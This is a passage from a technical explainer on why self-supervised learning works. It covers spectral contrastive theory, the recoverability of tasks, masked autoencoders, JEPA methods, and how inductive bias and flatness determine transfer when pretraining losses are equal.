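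If the views form fewer than k/2 natural clusters, any such division must split a well-connected cluster, which makes ρ large. A class may consist of several clusters, as when a disease looks different on different crops. This theory is much more realistic than the latent-class account because it doesn't require the two views to be independent given the class.

The theorem doesn't give a number for a real dataset, because its constants are unspecified and α and ρ are hard to measure. The graph also covers all possible photographs, while in an actual training set two photographs almost never produce the same view. The links therefore have an effect only if the network treats nearly identical views alike.

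### Which tasks survive

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, turned the spectral account into a measure for individual tasks. They assume that the program draws the two views, X₁ and X₂, independently from the same photograph. The encoder F outputs r numbers and maximises the average of F(X₁)·F(X₂). Each number must have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two may be correlated. These constraints centre and whiten the representation, which rules out collapse.

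Their main tool is the two-view operator T. It takes any function f of a view and replaces it with the average value of f on the other view:

(Tf)(x) = E[f(X₂) | X₁ = x].

If f is +1 for rust and −1 for healthy, as in the example, then Tf is 0.9 for a view that shows rust and −0.9 for one that doesn't, so f is an eigenfunction of T with eigenvalue 0.9. T has the same eigenvalues as the matrix that HaoChen and colleagues use. Each eigenvalue is the correlation between a property's values in the two views, so it measures how stable that property is.

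To describe which properties the best encoder keeps, we write ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on for the eigenfunctions with mean 0 and variance 1, ordered from most to least stable, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for their eigenvalues.

1. Any single number that the encoder might output is a mixture f = c₁ψ₁ + c₂ψ₂ + …, and a variance of 1 means that c₁² + c₂² + … = 1.
2. The agreement between two views is then λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …, a weighted average of the eigenvalues.
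3. This average is highest when all the weight is on λ₁, so the best single number is ψ₁.
4. A further number must be uncorrelated with ψ₁, so the best available choice is ψ₂, and so on up to ψ_r.

The optimum keeps the r most stable properties and discards the rest. If λ_r is strictly larger than the next eigenvalue, the representation is identifiable up to rotation and reflection. This is stronger than the result for word prediction, which allows any invertible change of coordinates.

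The labels come in only at the end. For a task with two equally common classes, let Y be +1 or −1. Luthra and colleagues define the recoverability of the task as

B = β₁² + β₂² + … + β_r², where β_j is the average of Y·ψ_j(X).

B lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of the label's variance that the best linear regression on the representation can explain. In the example, views that agree about rust 95% of the time must each show the leaf's true condition 97.4% of the time. This gives β = 0.974 − 0.026, or about 0.949, and B = 0.9. With r = 1, the encoder keeps rust and discards the light, so B is 0.9 when the label is whether the leaf is rusted or healthy, and 0 when the label is whether the light is warm or cool. For labels decided by coin tosses, B is 0 whatever the encoder keeps.

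### Collapse in one direction

In networks trained with labels, all members of a class often end up with nearly the same representation, a pattern known as neural collapse. A self-supervised encoder can't do this for every possible task at once, and Luthra and colleagues show that it doesn't need to. They measure the spread within the two classes by adding their variances and dividing by the squared distance between the class averages. For a centred and whitened representation, the results depend only on r and B:

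- the spread in all directions together is (r − B)/(2B);
- the spread along the line between the class averages is (1 − B)/(2B).

For B = 0.9 and r = 10, these are 5.1 and 0.056. The class averages are 1.90 apart, and the typical deviation along the line between them is 0.32, so the classes are well separated. Photographs of the same disease still differ widely in the other nine directions, where the encoder can represent species, background or anything else stable across views. Even with B = 1, the total spread would be 4.5.

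Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, had already observed this pattern during training. They trained encoders on a subset of ImageNet with SimCLR, VICReg, DINOv2 and MAE, which fills in hidden image patches. The spread along the line between class averages, measured using the variance of one class at a time, fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the total spread fell only modestly. This happened with four quite different objectives, so it isn't peculiar to contrastive learning.

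One representation can serve many tasks in this way because unrelated tasks use nearly perpendicular directions. In the theory of Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, if two tasks have unrelated labels and each has B = 0.9, the angle between their directions is at least 83° (a cosine of at most 0.11). Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti saw the same tendency in artificial images whose colour, background, shape and size varied independently. Directions for different properties overlapped substantially before training and were almost perpendicular afterwards.

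### How many labels are enough?

Recoverability also limits the error of a classifier that has seen only a few labels. With m labelled examples per class, the nearest-average classifier has an expected error of at most

(1 − B) + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB).

The 1 − B at the start bounds the error when labels are unlimited. In that case the classifier computes the score w·F(x), where w is the average of Y·F(X), and makes a mistake when the score has the wrong sign. The score multiplied by the true label has mean B and variance B(1 − B). Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can fall far below its mean. Here it bounds the error by B(1 − B)/(B(1 − B) + B²), which simplifies to 1 − B.

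The (r − B)/m term is the error from estimating class averages in r dimensions with m examples per class. The last term, usually tiny, accounts for the chance that the estimated direction points the wrong way.

For B = 0.9 and 10 dimensions, the bound works out as follows:

| Labels per class | 1 − B | (r − B)/m | Last term | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.006 | 1.016 |
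| 23 | 0.1 | 0.396 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.009 | under 0.001 | 0.109 |

With 100 labels per class, the classifier is wrong at most about 19% of the time. With 10, the bound on its error rate exceeds 100%, so it gives no information. The bound guarantees better results than guessing only with at least 23 labels per class.

The bound is loose even with unlimited labels because it uses only the mean and variance of the score. In the rust example, B is also 0.9, but the classifier would be wrong only when the view itself is misleading, which happens 2.6% of the time.

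More dimensions can raise B by keeping a less stable property that the task needs, but they also make the averages harder to estimate. If B stayed at 0.9 with 100 dimensions, 100 labels per class would give a bound of 1.09.

These results hold under fairly strict conditions. The account of which properties survive applies to the population optimum, which no real training run reaches exactly. The formulas for spread and error hold for any encoder, optimal or not, but only if its representation is centred and whitened and the task has two equally common classes.

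Most methods don't whiten their representations exactly, so Luthra, Bryant and colleagues also analysed simplified versions of other objectives. A penalty on variance and correlation, similar to those in VICReg and Barlow Twins, selects the same r properties but stretches the more stable ones, which changes distances unless the user whitens the features afterwards. Predicting one view's representation from the other's, as BYOL and SimSiam do, also selects these properties. However, the simplified version imposes whitening from outside and leaves out the slowly updated teacher, so it doesn't explain how the teacher prevents collapse.

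### Tests on photographs of faces

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues tested the theory mainly on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, each labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained encoders on these photographs with W-MSE and VICReg, and also used three encoders already trained on ImageNet.

Some attributes were much easier to recover than others. For the easiest, B came close to 1 with a moderate number of dimensions, but the average over all 40 attributes was clearly lower. The trained encoders had higher recoverability than an untrained encoder across a broad range of dimensions, so some of the recoverability came from training.

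The team then estimated B on one half of the training photographs and used it to predict the spread between class averages on the other half. The predictions were accurate over a more than hundredfold range. But the formula is true of any whitened representation, including one from an untrained network, so the match mainly shows that estimates of B carry over to new photographs.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues ran a more demanding test of the claim that useful information lies in the stable directions. For each encoder, they found the directions that were most stable across views, without using labels, and calculated B from those alone. For the ImageNet encoders, the result was typically within 0.05 of the value for the whole representation, even though they kept only 263 of 1,280 directions in one case and about 800 of 2,048 in the others. Close agreement was expected for the encoders trained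 on faces, because the retained directions covered nearly the whole space in which the training objective operates. The test can't show whether training found the most stable properties of the photographs themselves, because the directions come from features that an encoder has already learned.

The observed error with few labels stayed below the bound in every case tested. For telling male from female faces with the W-MSE encoder, the bound was 0.490 with one label per class, 0.223 with 10 and 0.161 with 500. Three earlier bounds were above 2 even with 500 labels, which made them uninformative. The researchers chose the number of dimensions, r, that gave the lowest bound in each case. With one label per class, the bound can fall below 1 only if r = 1, and a value of 0.490 then requires B to be about 0.81. So the most stable direction in that encoder separates male from female faces fairly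 well on its own.

### People choose the views

Someone must specify how to make the views before the theory can identify which tasks survive. In the rust example, suppose the training program stops changing the colours, while the photographs, the architecture and the form of the objective stay the same. Two views now agree about the light 99% of the time, so the eigenvalue for light rises from 0.2 to 0.98, above the 0.9 for rust. An encoder with one dimension then keeps the light and discards the rust, and B for rust falls from 0.9 to 0.

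Features that stay the same across views are also not always useful. If a photographer's watermark covers the whole picture, it will appear in every crop, and training rewards the encoder for representing it as much as for representing the leaf. Conversely, random colour changes may lead an encoder to discard hair colour even when it would be useful, and badly chosen views make the learned features measurably worse.

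People therefore choose views with some idea of what should stay the same. When Luthra, Bryant and colleagues trained encoders on faces, they made each crop cover at least 20% of the picture, instead of the usual ImageNet minimum of 8%, to preserve more of the face's structure. They also shifted hues less and converted fewer pictures to greyscale than in the ImageNet version of the procedure.

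## Why does filling in hidden parts of images and video work?

A method that matches views depends heavily on the alterations people choose. Filling in hidden parts needs fewer such choices, because the photograph itself supplies the target. The best-known method of this kind is the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. One training step goes like this:

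1. The program cuts a photograph into 196 square patches and removes 147 of them at random.
2. The encoder, a transformer, computes representations of the 49 patches that remain.
3. A smaller network, the decoder, receives these representations and the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the missing pixels.
4. The objective is the mean squared error over the missing pixels.

After pretraining, engineers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. Collapse, where the encoder gives every photograph the same representation, is not a danger here because the decoder must predict fixed pixels. If the encoder collapsed, the decoder would make the same guess every time, and the error would be large.

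The encoder scored 84.9% on ImageNet after fine-tuning when random crops were the only important alteration to the images, and 84.0% without the crops. The same network trained on labels from the start scored 82.5%.

### Why hide three quarters of the picture?

BERT typically hides 15% of the words in a text. Kaiming He and colleagues found that images need a much higher rate. Accuracy under a linear probe rose from 54.6% to a peak of 73.5% as they increased the hidden share of each image to about 75%. Fine-tuned accuracy was less sensitive to the rate, and any rate from 40% to 80% worked well.

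Their explanation is that neighbouring patches are highly redundant. If one patch is missing from the middle of a leaf, the decoder can fill it in by continuing the surrounding colours, without the network needing to represent that the object is a leaf. This shortcut often fails when most of the picture is missing.

In a variation that supports this explanation, the team kept one patch in every four in a regular grid, which also hides 75% of the image but leaves a visible patch beside every hidden one. The reconstructions were sharper than with random masking, but the linear probe scored only 66.0%, so good reconstructions don't guarantee good features.

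### When the label links the two parts

In *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020) give a condition under which learning to predict hidden pixels must help with predicting labels. X₁ is the visible part of an input, X₂ is the hidden part, and Y is the downstream label. They first assume that X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given Y, which means that once we know the label, the visible part gives no further information about the hidden part.

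The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of X₂ given X₁. Under conditional independence, it equals

E[X₂ | X₁] = Σ_y p(y | X₁) · E[X₂ | Y = y].

The visible part affects this prediction only through the probabilities of the labels. Suppose the hidden part of a leaf is 60% brown on average if the leaf is rusty and 10% brown if it is healthy. If the visible part makes rust 80% likely, the best prediction is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50% brown. A linear probe can recover the probability of rust from that number, since (50 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.8. With more classes, this works as long as no class's average is a weighted sum of the others. If rusty and healthy leaves were equally brown on average, the prediction would not help tell them apart.

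Real pictures break this assumption, just as they break the similar one in the latent-class theory of matching views. Lee and colleagues therefore allow extra hidden variables. To fill in the front of a building, for instance, it helps to know the architectural style as well as the label "building". They also allow some dependence to remain. Up to logarithmic factors, the error of a linear probe is then at most

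σ²·d/n + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²)/β².

- σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of values in the hidden part and n is the number of labelled examples.
- ε_CI measures the dependence between the two parts that the label and the extra variables leave unexplained.
- ε_pre is the error of the learned prediction compared with the best possible one.
- β measures how strongly the hidden part depends on the label and the extra variables.

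More labels shrink only the first term. We also can't add variables freely to make ε_CI vanish, because d must be at least the number of combinations of labels and extra variables. The 147 hidden patches contain 112,896 colour values, so with 44 diseases, twelve yes-or-no properties are already too many, since they give 180,224 combinations.

### Learning every feature of a class

Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Why Mask-Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, object that two parts of an image have much in common that the label doesn't explain. They assume instead that each class has several features, such as a car's wheels, front and side windows, and that any one of them is enough to identify the class. Most images show all of their class's features, but a fraction μ show only one clearly.

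An earlier result by other researchers describes how a simple network trained only on labels behaves in this setting. For each class, the network tends to learn whichever feature best matches its random starting weights and neglect the other. It then misclassifies about half of the photographs that show only one feature clearly. If μ is 20%, the total error is about 10%.

Pan and colleagues proved that mask reconstruction avoids this in a two-layer encoder with many small filters. After pretraining, at least one filter responds to each feature, and no filter responds to more than one. After fine-tuning, the network classifies nearly all new photographs correctly, including those with a single clear feature.

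The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the features are perpendicular to one another and that the labelled photographs come from the same distribution as the pretraining ones. The team also tested the idea on a standard 50-layer network. Accuracy on ImageNet was 78.0% with mask pretraining and 76.2% with labels alone. Heat maps often showed the pretrained network using several parts of an object where the network trained only with labels used one. This agrees with the theory, although heat maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses.

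### Reconstruction favours large differences in pixels

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that reconstruction spends an encoder's capacity on the wrong things. Their argument starts with an autoencoder that only multiplies by matrices. The best such encoder with K outputs keeps the K directions in which the pixels vary most. Suppose overall brightness has a variance of 100 and the texture of rust spots has a variance of 1. An encoder with one output can keep brightness and leave an error of 1, or keep the texture and leave an error of 100. It keeps brightness. (The robot's autoencoder in the first section lost its ping-pong ball for the same reason.)

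To find out where the useful information lies, they split the images of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by variance. They then trained and tested a classifier on the filtered images:

| What remains of each image | Share of pixel variance | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The directions that vary most | 90% | 45% |
| The directions that vary least | 20% | 55% |

The images that kept far less of the variance were easier to classify, but this difference depended on the data. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification used nearly the same directions.

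A large enough encoder can keep both kinds of information, but it learns the low-variance directions last. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why masked autoencoders need such long training. They also trained pairs of autoencoders, using labels as an additional signal for one of each pair. Networks with the same reconstruction error could have anywhere from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on ten ImageNet categories, so we can't judge the features by reconstruction error alone.

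Masking partly solves this problem. In the matrix model, adding random noise to every pixel doesn't change which directions the encoder should keep, because it adds the same variance in every direction and leaves their order unchanged. Hiding pixels does change which ones it should keep, and on complex images such as CIFAR-100 the new directions were better for classification. But the best patch size varied between datasets, and most forms of masking made results worse on simple images of handwritten digits.

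The MAE experiments are consistent with the argument about variance. Linear probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3% when He and colleagues reduced the target to the directions in which patches vary most, and rose to 73.9% when they instead rescaled each patch to the same contrast. These changes are small, though, and reconstruction may not be at fault in every design. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) found that an autoencoder with an added prediction task could beat a method that predicts representations, and called it premature to dismiss reconstruction.

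### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Another remedy is to stop predicting pixels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the hidden part, which can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. I-JEPA, the version for images from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), has three networks:

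- The context encoder computes representations of the visible patches.
- The target encoder processes the whole picture, and the program picks out its representations of four large blocks.
- The predictor receives the context encoder's output and the position of a block, and predicts the target encoder's representations there.

The error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations. Collapse is a danger again because the network now produces its own targets.

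I-JEPA avoids this much as BYOL does, with a target encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the context encoder. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation of why this works for V-JEPA, the video version. If the predictor is always close to optimal, the context encoder can lower the error only by capturing more information about the hidden part. They hypothesize that the slow target gives the predictor time to stay close to optimal. Their argument takes the target as given, so it doesn't prove that the target stays informative.

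Predicting representations made a very large difference for I-JEPA. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, a linear probe scored 66.9%, compared with 40.7% for a version that predicted pixels. But Bardes and colleagues found much smaller gaps when they trained two video encoders on the same data, with the same masks and for the same number of steps:

| Test | Predicting pixels | Predicting representations |
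|---|---|---|
| Kinetics actions, frozen encoder | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Something-Something actions, frozen encoder | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet categories, frozen encoder | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Kinetics actions, fine-tuned | 85.4% | 85.6% |

Their classifier for frozen encoders was nonlinear, which may be why the gaps were smaller. Pixel prediction can also preserve details that representation prediction loses. A linear probe counted objects correctly in 90.5% of artificial scenes using features from MAE, which predicts pixels, and in 86.7% using features from I-JEPA, which predicts representations.

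The two kinds of target also need different masks. The table compares ImageNet accuracy when the program hid scattered patches with accuracy when it hid large blocks. The tests differ between rows, so only numbers within the same row are comparable.

| Method | Scattered patches | Large blocks |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (pixels) | 73.5% | 63.9% |
| I-JEPA (representations, 1% of labels) | 17.6% | 54.2% |
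| V-JEPA (representations, video) | 55.6% | 72.8% |

This may be because the target encoder processes the whole image, so its representations of neighbouring patches have much in common and scattered gaps are too easy to fill. None of the theories above predicts the reversal.

### LeJEPA and the bell curve

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, wanted to replace the slowly updated target encoder and similar devices with one penalty. They first concluded that when the downstream task is unknown, representations should form an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that follows a bell curve with the same variance in every direction.

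They prove that if a linear probe's training penalises large weights and the variances are unequal, there is always some task on which the probe has a larger systematic error than it would with equal variances. Without that penalty, equal variances make the probe's weights vary least between training sets. With n labels and label noise σ², the total variance of the weights is σ²/n times the sum of 1/λ over all directions, where λ is the variance in each direction. That sum is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, and about 5.6 for variances of 1.8 and 0.2.

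These results for linear probes are weaker than they sound. The first covers only the worst case, and a probe can do better with unequal variances when the task depends on a high-variance direction. The second covers only the probe's weights, since a probe without a penalty can undo any stretching of the representation and make the same predictions as it would without the stretching.

The Gaussian shape comes from a third result, for classifiers that average the labels of nearby examples. Among distributions with the same overall variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the main term of these classifiers' systematic error, or an upper bound on it, depending on the classifier.

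The penalty, called SIGReg, pushes the representations towards this shape:

1. The program draws a few hundred random directions and projects a batch of representations onto each, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
2. A statistical test measures how far each list is from a standard bell curve.
3. The average of these measurements is the penalty, and the program draws new directions at the next step.

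This works because a distribution whose projections match the Gaussian in every direction must itself be that Gaussian. A collapsed encoder fails the test in every direction. The full objective adds the penalty to a term that brings the views of each photograph together, and one number sets the balance between the two.

LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet under a linear probe, about the same as I-JEPA's 79.3% with an encoder of the same size, so its advantage is simplicity, not accuracy on this test. Like uniformity, the penalty doesn't determine which photographs should be close together, so the meaning of the features still has to come from the views, the data and the architecture.

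LeJEPA's protection against collapse also has a gap because, like many joint-embedding methods, it applies its penalty after a few extra layers that engineers later discard. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *λ-JEPA*. Suppose the encoder outputs (X, 0), where X is −1, 0 or 1, and the extra layers turn this into (X, |X|). The final output varies in two dimensions, but the encoder's output varies in only one. They found the same pattern in trained networks. Adding a penalty on the encoder's output gave better results than LeJEPA on ImageNet and on average across eight other image datasets.

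### Why do MAE features probe poorly and fine-tune well?

The MAE encoder that scored 73.5% under a linear probe reached 81.0% when He and colleagues fine-tuned only the last of its 24 blocks of layers, and 84.9% when they fine-tuned all of them. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scored higher than MAE under the linear probe but lower when they fine-tuned one or more blocks.

With a decoder of only one block, the linear probe scored 65.5%, but fine-tuning still gave 84.8%. This is probably partly because the encoder's last layers were doing work specific to reconstructing pixels, which a deeper decoder can take over and fine-tuning can undo. The 81.0% result also suggests that the 23 frozen blocks contain much of the useful information, but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

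The theories don't explain why reconstruction leaves the information in that form. Lee and colleagues show that labels can be a linear function of the prediction itself, which MAE's decoder produces several layers after the encoder's output. If that distance explained the poor probe results, the probe should work better with a shallow decoder, which puts the encoder's output closer to the prediction, but it worked worse. In the simplified network that Pan and colleagues studied, each filter responds to at most one feature, so a linear classifier should do well. The variance argument gives a reason for the poor probe results, but not for how much accuracy tuning one block recovers.

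## Can the pretraining objective alone explain the result?

Most of the theorems in the last three sections bound the downstream error of an encoder that has a low pretraining loss. Such a bound can be useful only if every encoder with the same low loss is useful. Often only some are, and then something besides the objective must determine which one training produces.

### Eight photographs with no views in common

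Suppose we pretrain an encoder on eight photographs, four of rusty leaves and four of healthy ones, and no view of one photograph could also be a view of another. The encoder outputs a single number and minimizes the spectral loss of HaoChen and colleagues, −2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

Suppose an encoder outputs +1 for every view of four photographs and −1 for every view of the other four. Both views in a positive pair get the same number, so the first term is −2. The second term is 1, so the total is −1, the lowest possible loss.

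The loss is −1 whichever four of the eight photographs get +1, so 70 encoders are tied. Two of them separate rusty from healthy leaves perfectly. With another 32, a linear probe gets at most six photographs right, and with the remaining 36 it does no better than guessing. With 1,000 photographs, half of them rusty, a linear probe on an encoder picked at random from the tied ones could typically reach about 51% accuracy.

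The spectral account relies on overlapping views because they would break the tie. Without overlaps, its measure of connectedness, ρ, is zero and its bound, α/ρ², is infinite, unless the encoder has very many dimensions. The condition Luthra and colleagues need for a unique optimum also fails without overlaps, because every property that is constant within each photograph has the same eigenvalue, 1.

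Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved a general version. (An inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.) Suppose there are N inputs, half in each class, whose views never overlap, and the representation has d numbers. For any encoder, there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher and whose error on the task is at least

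½ − O(√(d·log N / N)).

The proof shuffles which input gets which representation. When d is small compared with N, a guarantee that depends only on the loss therefore cannot rule out an encoder that barely beats guessing.

### How much do real views overlap?

Saunshi and colleagues tested how much views of different photographs overlap by training a network to identify which of 5,000 photographs in the same CIFAR-10 category a view came from. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views, so the overlap was very small. With so little overlap, the guarantee of HaoChen and colleagues multiplies any excess over the lowest possible loss by at least about 10,000, ignoring constants. No real training run gets close enough to the minimum to offset that factor. However, 5,000 photographs are a sparse sample of all possible ones, so the true overlap may be larger.

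An artificial dataset shows what can happen without any overlap. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few. To make a view, the program multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0 and 1. This doesn't change their signs, so each view still identifies its input.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss, useful features | 4.939 | 100% |
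| Lowest possible loss, useless features | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained fully connected network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss in the table but the best accuracy of the three trained encoders. Penalizing large weights raised accuracy by 15 points and left the loss almost unchanged.

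On CIFAR-10, Saunshi and colleagues compared a convolutional network (ResNet-18) with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which build in fewer assumptions about images. With the usual alterations, including random crops, accuracy at a given loss was similar for all three. It differed more without cropping and flipping. They then added a few random-looking pixels that identified each photograph, so that altered versions of different photographs could never be the same. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18, but their features were almost useless for classification. ResNet-18 was unaffected by the extra pixels and classified well. All measurements used new images, so overfitting can't explain the difference.

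Experiments with news articles on four topics gave a similar result. The simplest encoder, which averaged the embeddings of an article's words and ignored their order, reached about 90% accuracy with every kind of view tested. When each view was one half of an article, a transformer and a recurrent network reached a low loss but had poor accuracy. Both did well once the whole article could also serve as a view. This is hard to explain by overlap, since adding the whole article makes overlap between different articles less likely.

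### Putting the architecture into the theory

In response, HaoChen and Ma (2022) extended the spectral account in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. They minimize the loss over the functions that a given architecture can compute, instead of over all functions.

A small example shows why restricting the encoder helps. Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe each photograph. The first, a, is +1 for rust and −1 for a healthy leaf, and b is +1 or −1 for two kinds of background. Each view keeps a and multiplies b by a random number between ½ and 1. An unrestricted encoder with one output can reach the lowest loss by outputting a, the sign of b, or their product, because all three stay the same across views. A linear encoder computes c₁a + c₂b, which changes between views unless c₂ is zero. It therefore keeps a, the feature that identifies rust.

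Suppose there are d such numbers and the views leave s of them unchanged. A linear encoder with s outputs is enough for any task that depends on one of the unchanged numbers. An unrestricted encoder can have as many as 2^(d−1) outputs and reach the lowest loss, yet still be useless for these tasks. For d = 20 and s = 3, the linear encoder succeeds with 3 outputs, while the unrestricted encoder can fail with 524,288.

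HaoChen and Ma found a similar advantage for convolutional networks when the label depends on a short pattern that can appear anywhere in the input. For a pattern of 3 numbers in a list of 100, a convolutional network needs 8 outputs, while a fully connected network can fail with fewer than 400 outputs.

Their general theorem divides the views into m clusters that the architecture can separate, each with a single downstream label. If the clusters are equally large, the squared error of a linear probe is at most

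(α/β) · 1/(1 − mα).

- α is the chance that the two views in a positive pair fall in different clusters.
- β measures how hard it is for the architecture to split a cluster further. For any function it can compute, divide the average squared difference within positive pairs by the average squared difference between random views from the same cluster. β is the smallest such ratio.

With ten clusters, α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the error is at most 0.022. If views never overlap, an unrestricted encoder can split any cluster along the boundaries between photographs, so β is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A more limited architecture can have a larger β on the same data, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee in some cases where the original account gives none.

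HaoChen and Ma tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 by measuring how much two views disagree when a network divides the images as well as it can into a given number of groups. Disagreement rose from 0.131 with 10 groups to 0.521 with 300 for ResNet-18, and from 0.072 to 0.389 for a vision transformer. So these networks could form a few well-separated groups but not hundreds. This evidence is indirect, though, because a modified ResNet-18 could tell 5,000 photographs apart when Saunshi and colleagues trained it to. The limit may come partly from the training procedure, which the theory leaves out. The theory also requires exactly as many outputs as clusters, since an encoder with more outputs might add unhelpful features and omit useful ones.

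In the examples so far, useful and useless encoders tie for the lowest loss. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an encoder that distorts the data has a lower loss than one that represents it faithfully. The inputs were points on a sphere, transformed in one of five ways. The researchers tested how well a linear function of the representation could recover the original coordinates. With a fully connected network, R² was at least 0.99 (1 is perfect) when positive pairs varied in all three coordinates. When one coordinate was the same within every pair, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the transformations and to 0.72 for the other.

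The reason is that an encoder can make positive pairs agree better by slightly shrinking the coordinates that vary. When the change is small, the better agreement improves the objective more than the less even spread of points worsens it. Encoders designed to undo the transformation still scored 0.88 or more, but their design already supplied much of the answer. On CIFAR-10, Zaliaduonis and colleagues also found that a convolutional network's advantage over a fully connected one grew when they left out cropping.

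### Language models with the same loss

Word prediction has the same problem. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) points out that a representation can contain numbers that the output layer ignores, and that the loss does not constrain them.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues looked for differences between trained networks with practically equal losses. They pretrained the networks to fill in hidden tokens in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss and generate as many examples as they needed. They then tested the networks' features with linear probes. One set of texts came from a random grammar, and the probes' tasks were to identify grammatical categories.

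| Representation | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Same architecture, trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true token probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The team trained the network in the middle row with an added objective that worsened downstream results while keeping the pretraining loss low. The last row uses the true probabilities as the representation, as in the sentence-completion theory of Saunshi, Malladi and Arora. It has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. Ordinary training therefore produced features more useful for these tasks than the true probabilities, consistent with the earlier GPT-2 results.

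Larger networks transferred better at the same pretraining loss. Their linear-probe accuracy was 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points higher on three kinds of artificial text. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues connect these differences to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter solution. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, and loss (ab − 1)² has zero loss at both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1. The trace is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Adding 0.01 to b raises the loss to 0.0001 at the first point and 0.01 at the second.

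Training on small random batches can move a network towards flatter solutions even after the loss has reached its minimum:

1. The hidden word is never completely predictable, so each batch still pushes the weights in some direction.
2. At the minimum, these pushes vary most in the directions where the loss is steepest.
3. With very small steps, the combined effect is a slow drift along the set of equally good solutions towards a smaller trace.

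The measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the network trained to transfer badly had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among networks of different sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the flattest solution has transferable features in one artificial language, made of matching brackets. A simple transformer can find a hidden bracket by counting opening and closing brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. The counting solution is the flattest. Given n labelled examples, it can then count mismatches in arbitrary strings with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% for n = 10.

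It is less clear whether flatness causes good transfer in general. The two settings of a and b compute the same function although their traces differ fiftyfold, so a small trace can't by itself make features useful. The drift theorem describes plain gradient descent with tiny steps, but the experiments used the AdamW optimiser. Language models trained on real text also don't get close to the lowest possible loss.

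### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a lower pretraining loss can come with worse results after fine-tuning. They compared versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored about 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of following instructions, and 2% lower on science questions. It did about as well as a version trained on half as much text.

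This did not happen with OLMo-7B, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo-1B versions also came from a single run in which the learning rate, the size of each training step, was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of training text.

Springer and colleagues removed this confound by pretraining small models (15 to 90 million weights) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights, the damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. The damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also grew with pretraining. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the decline on some tasks but not others.

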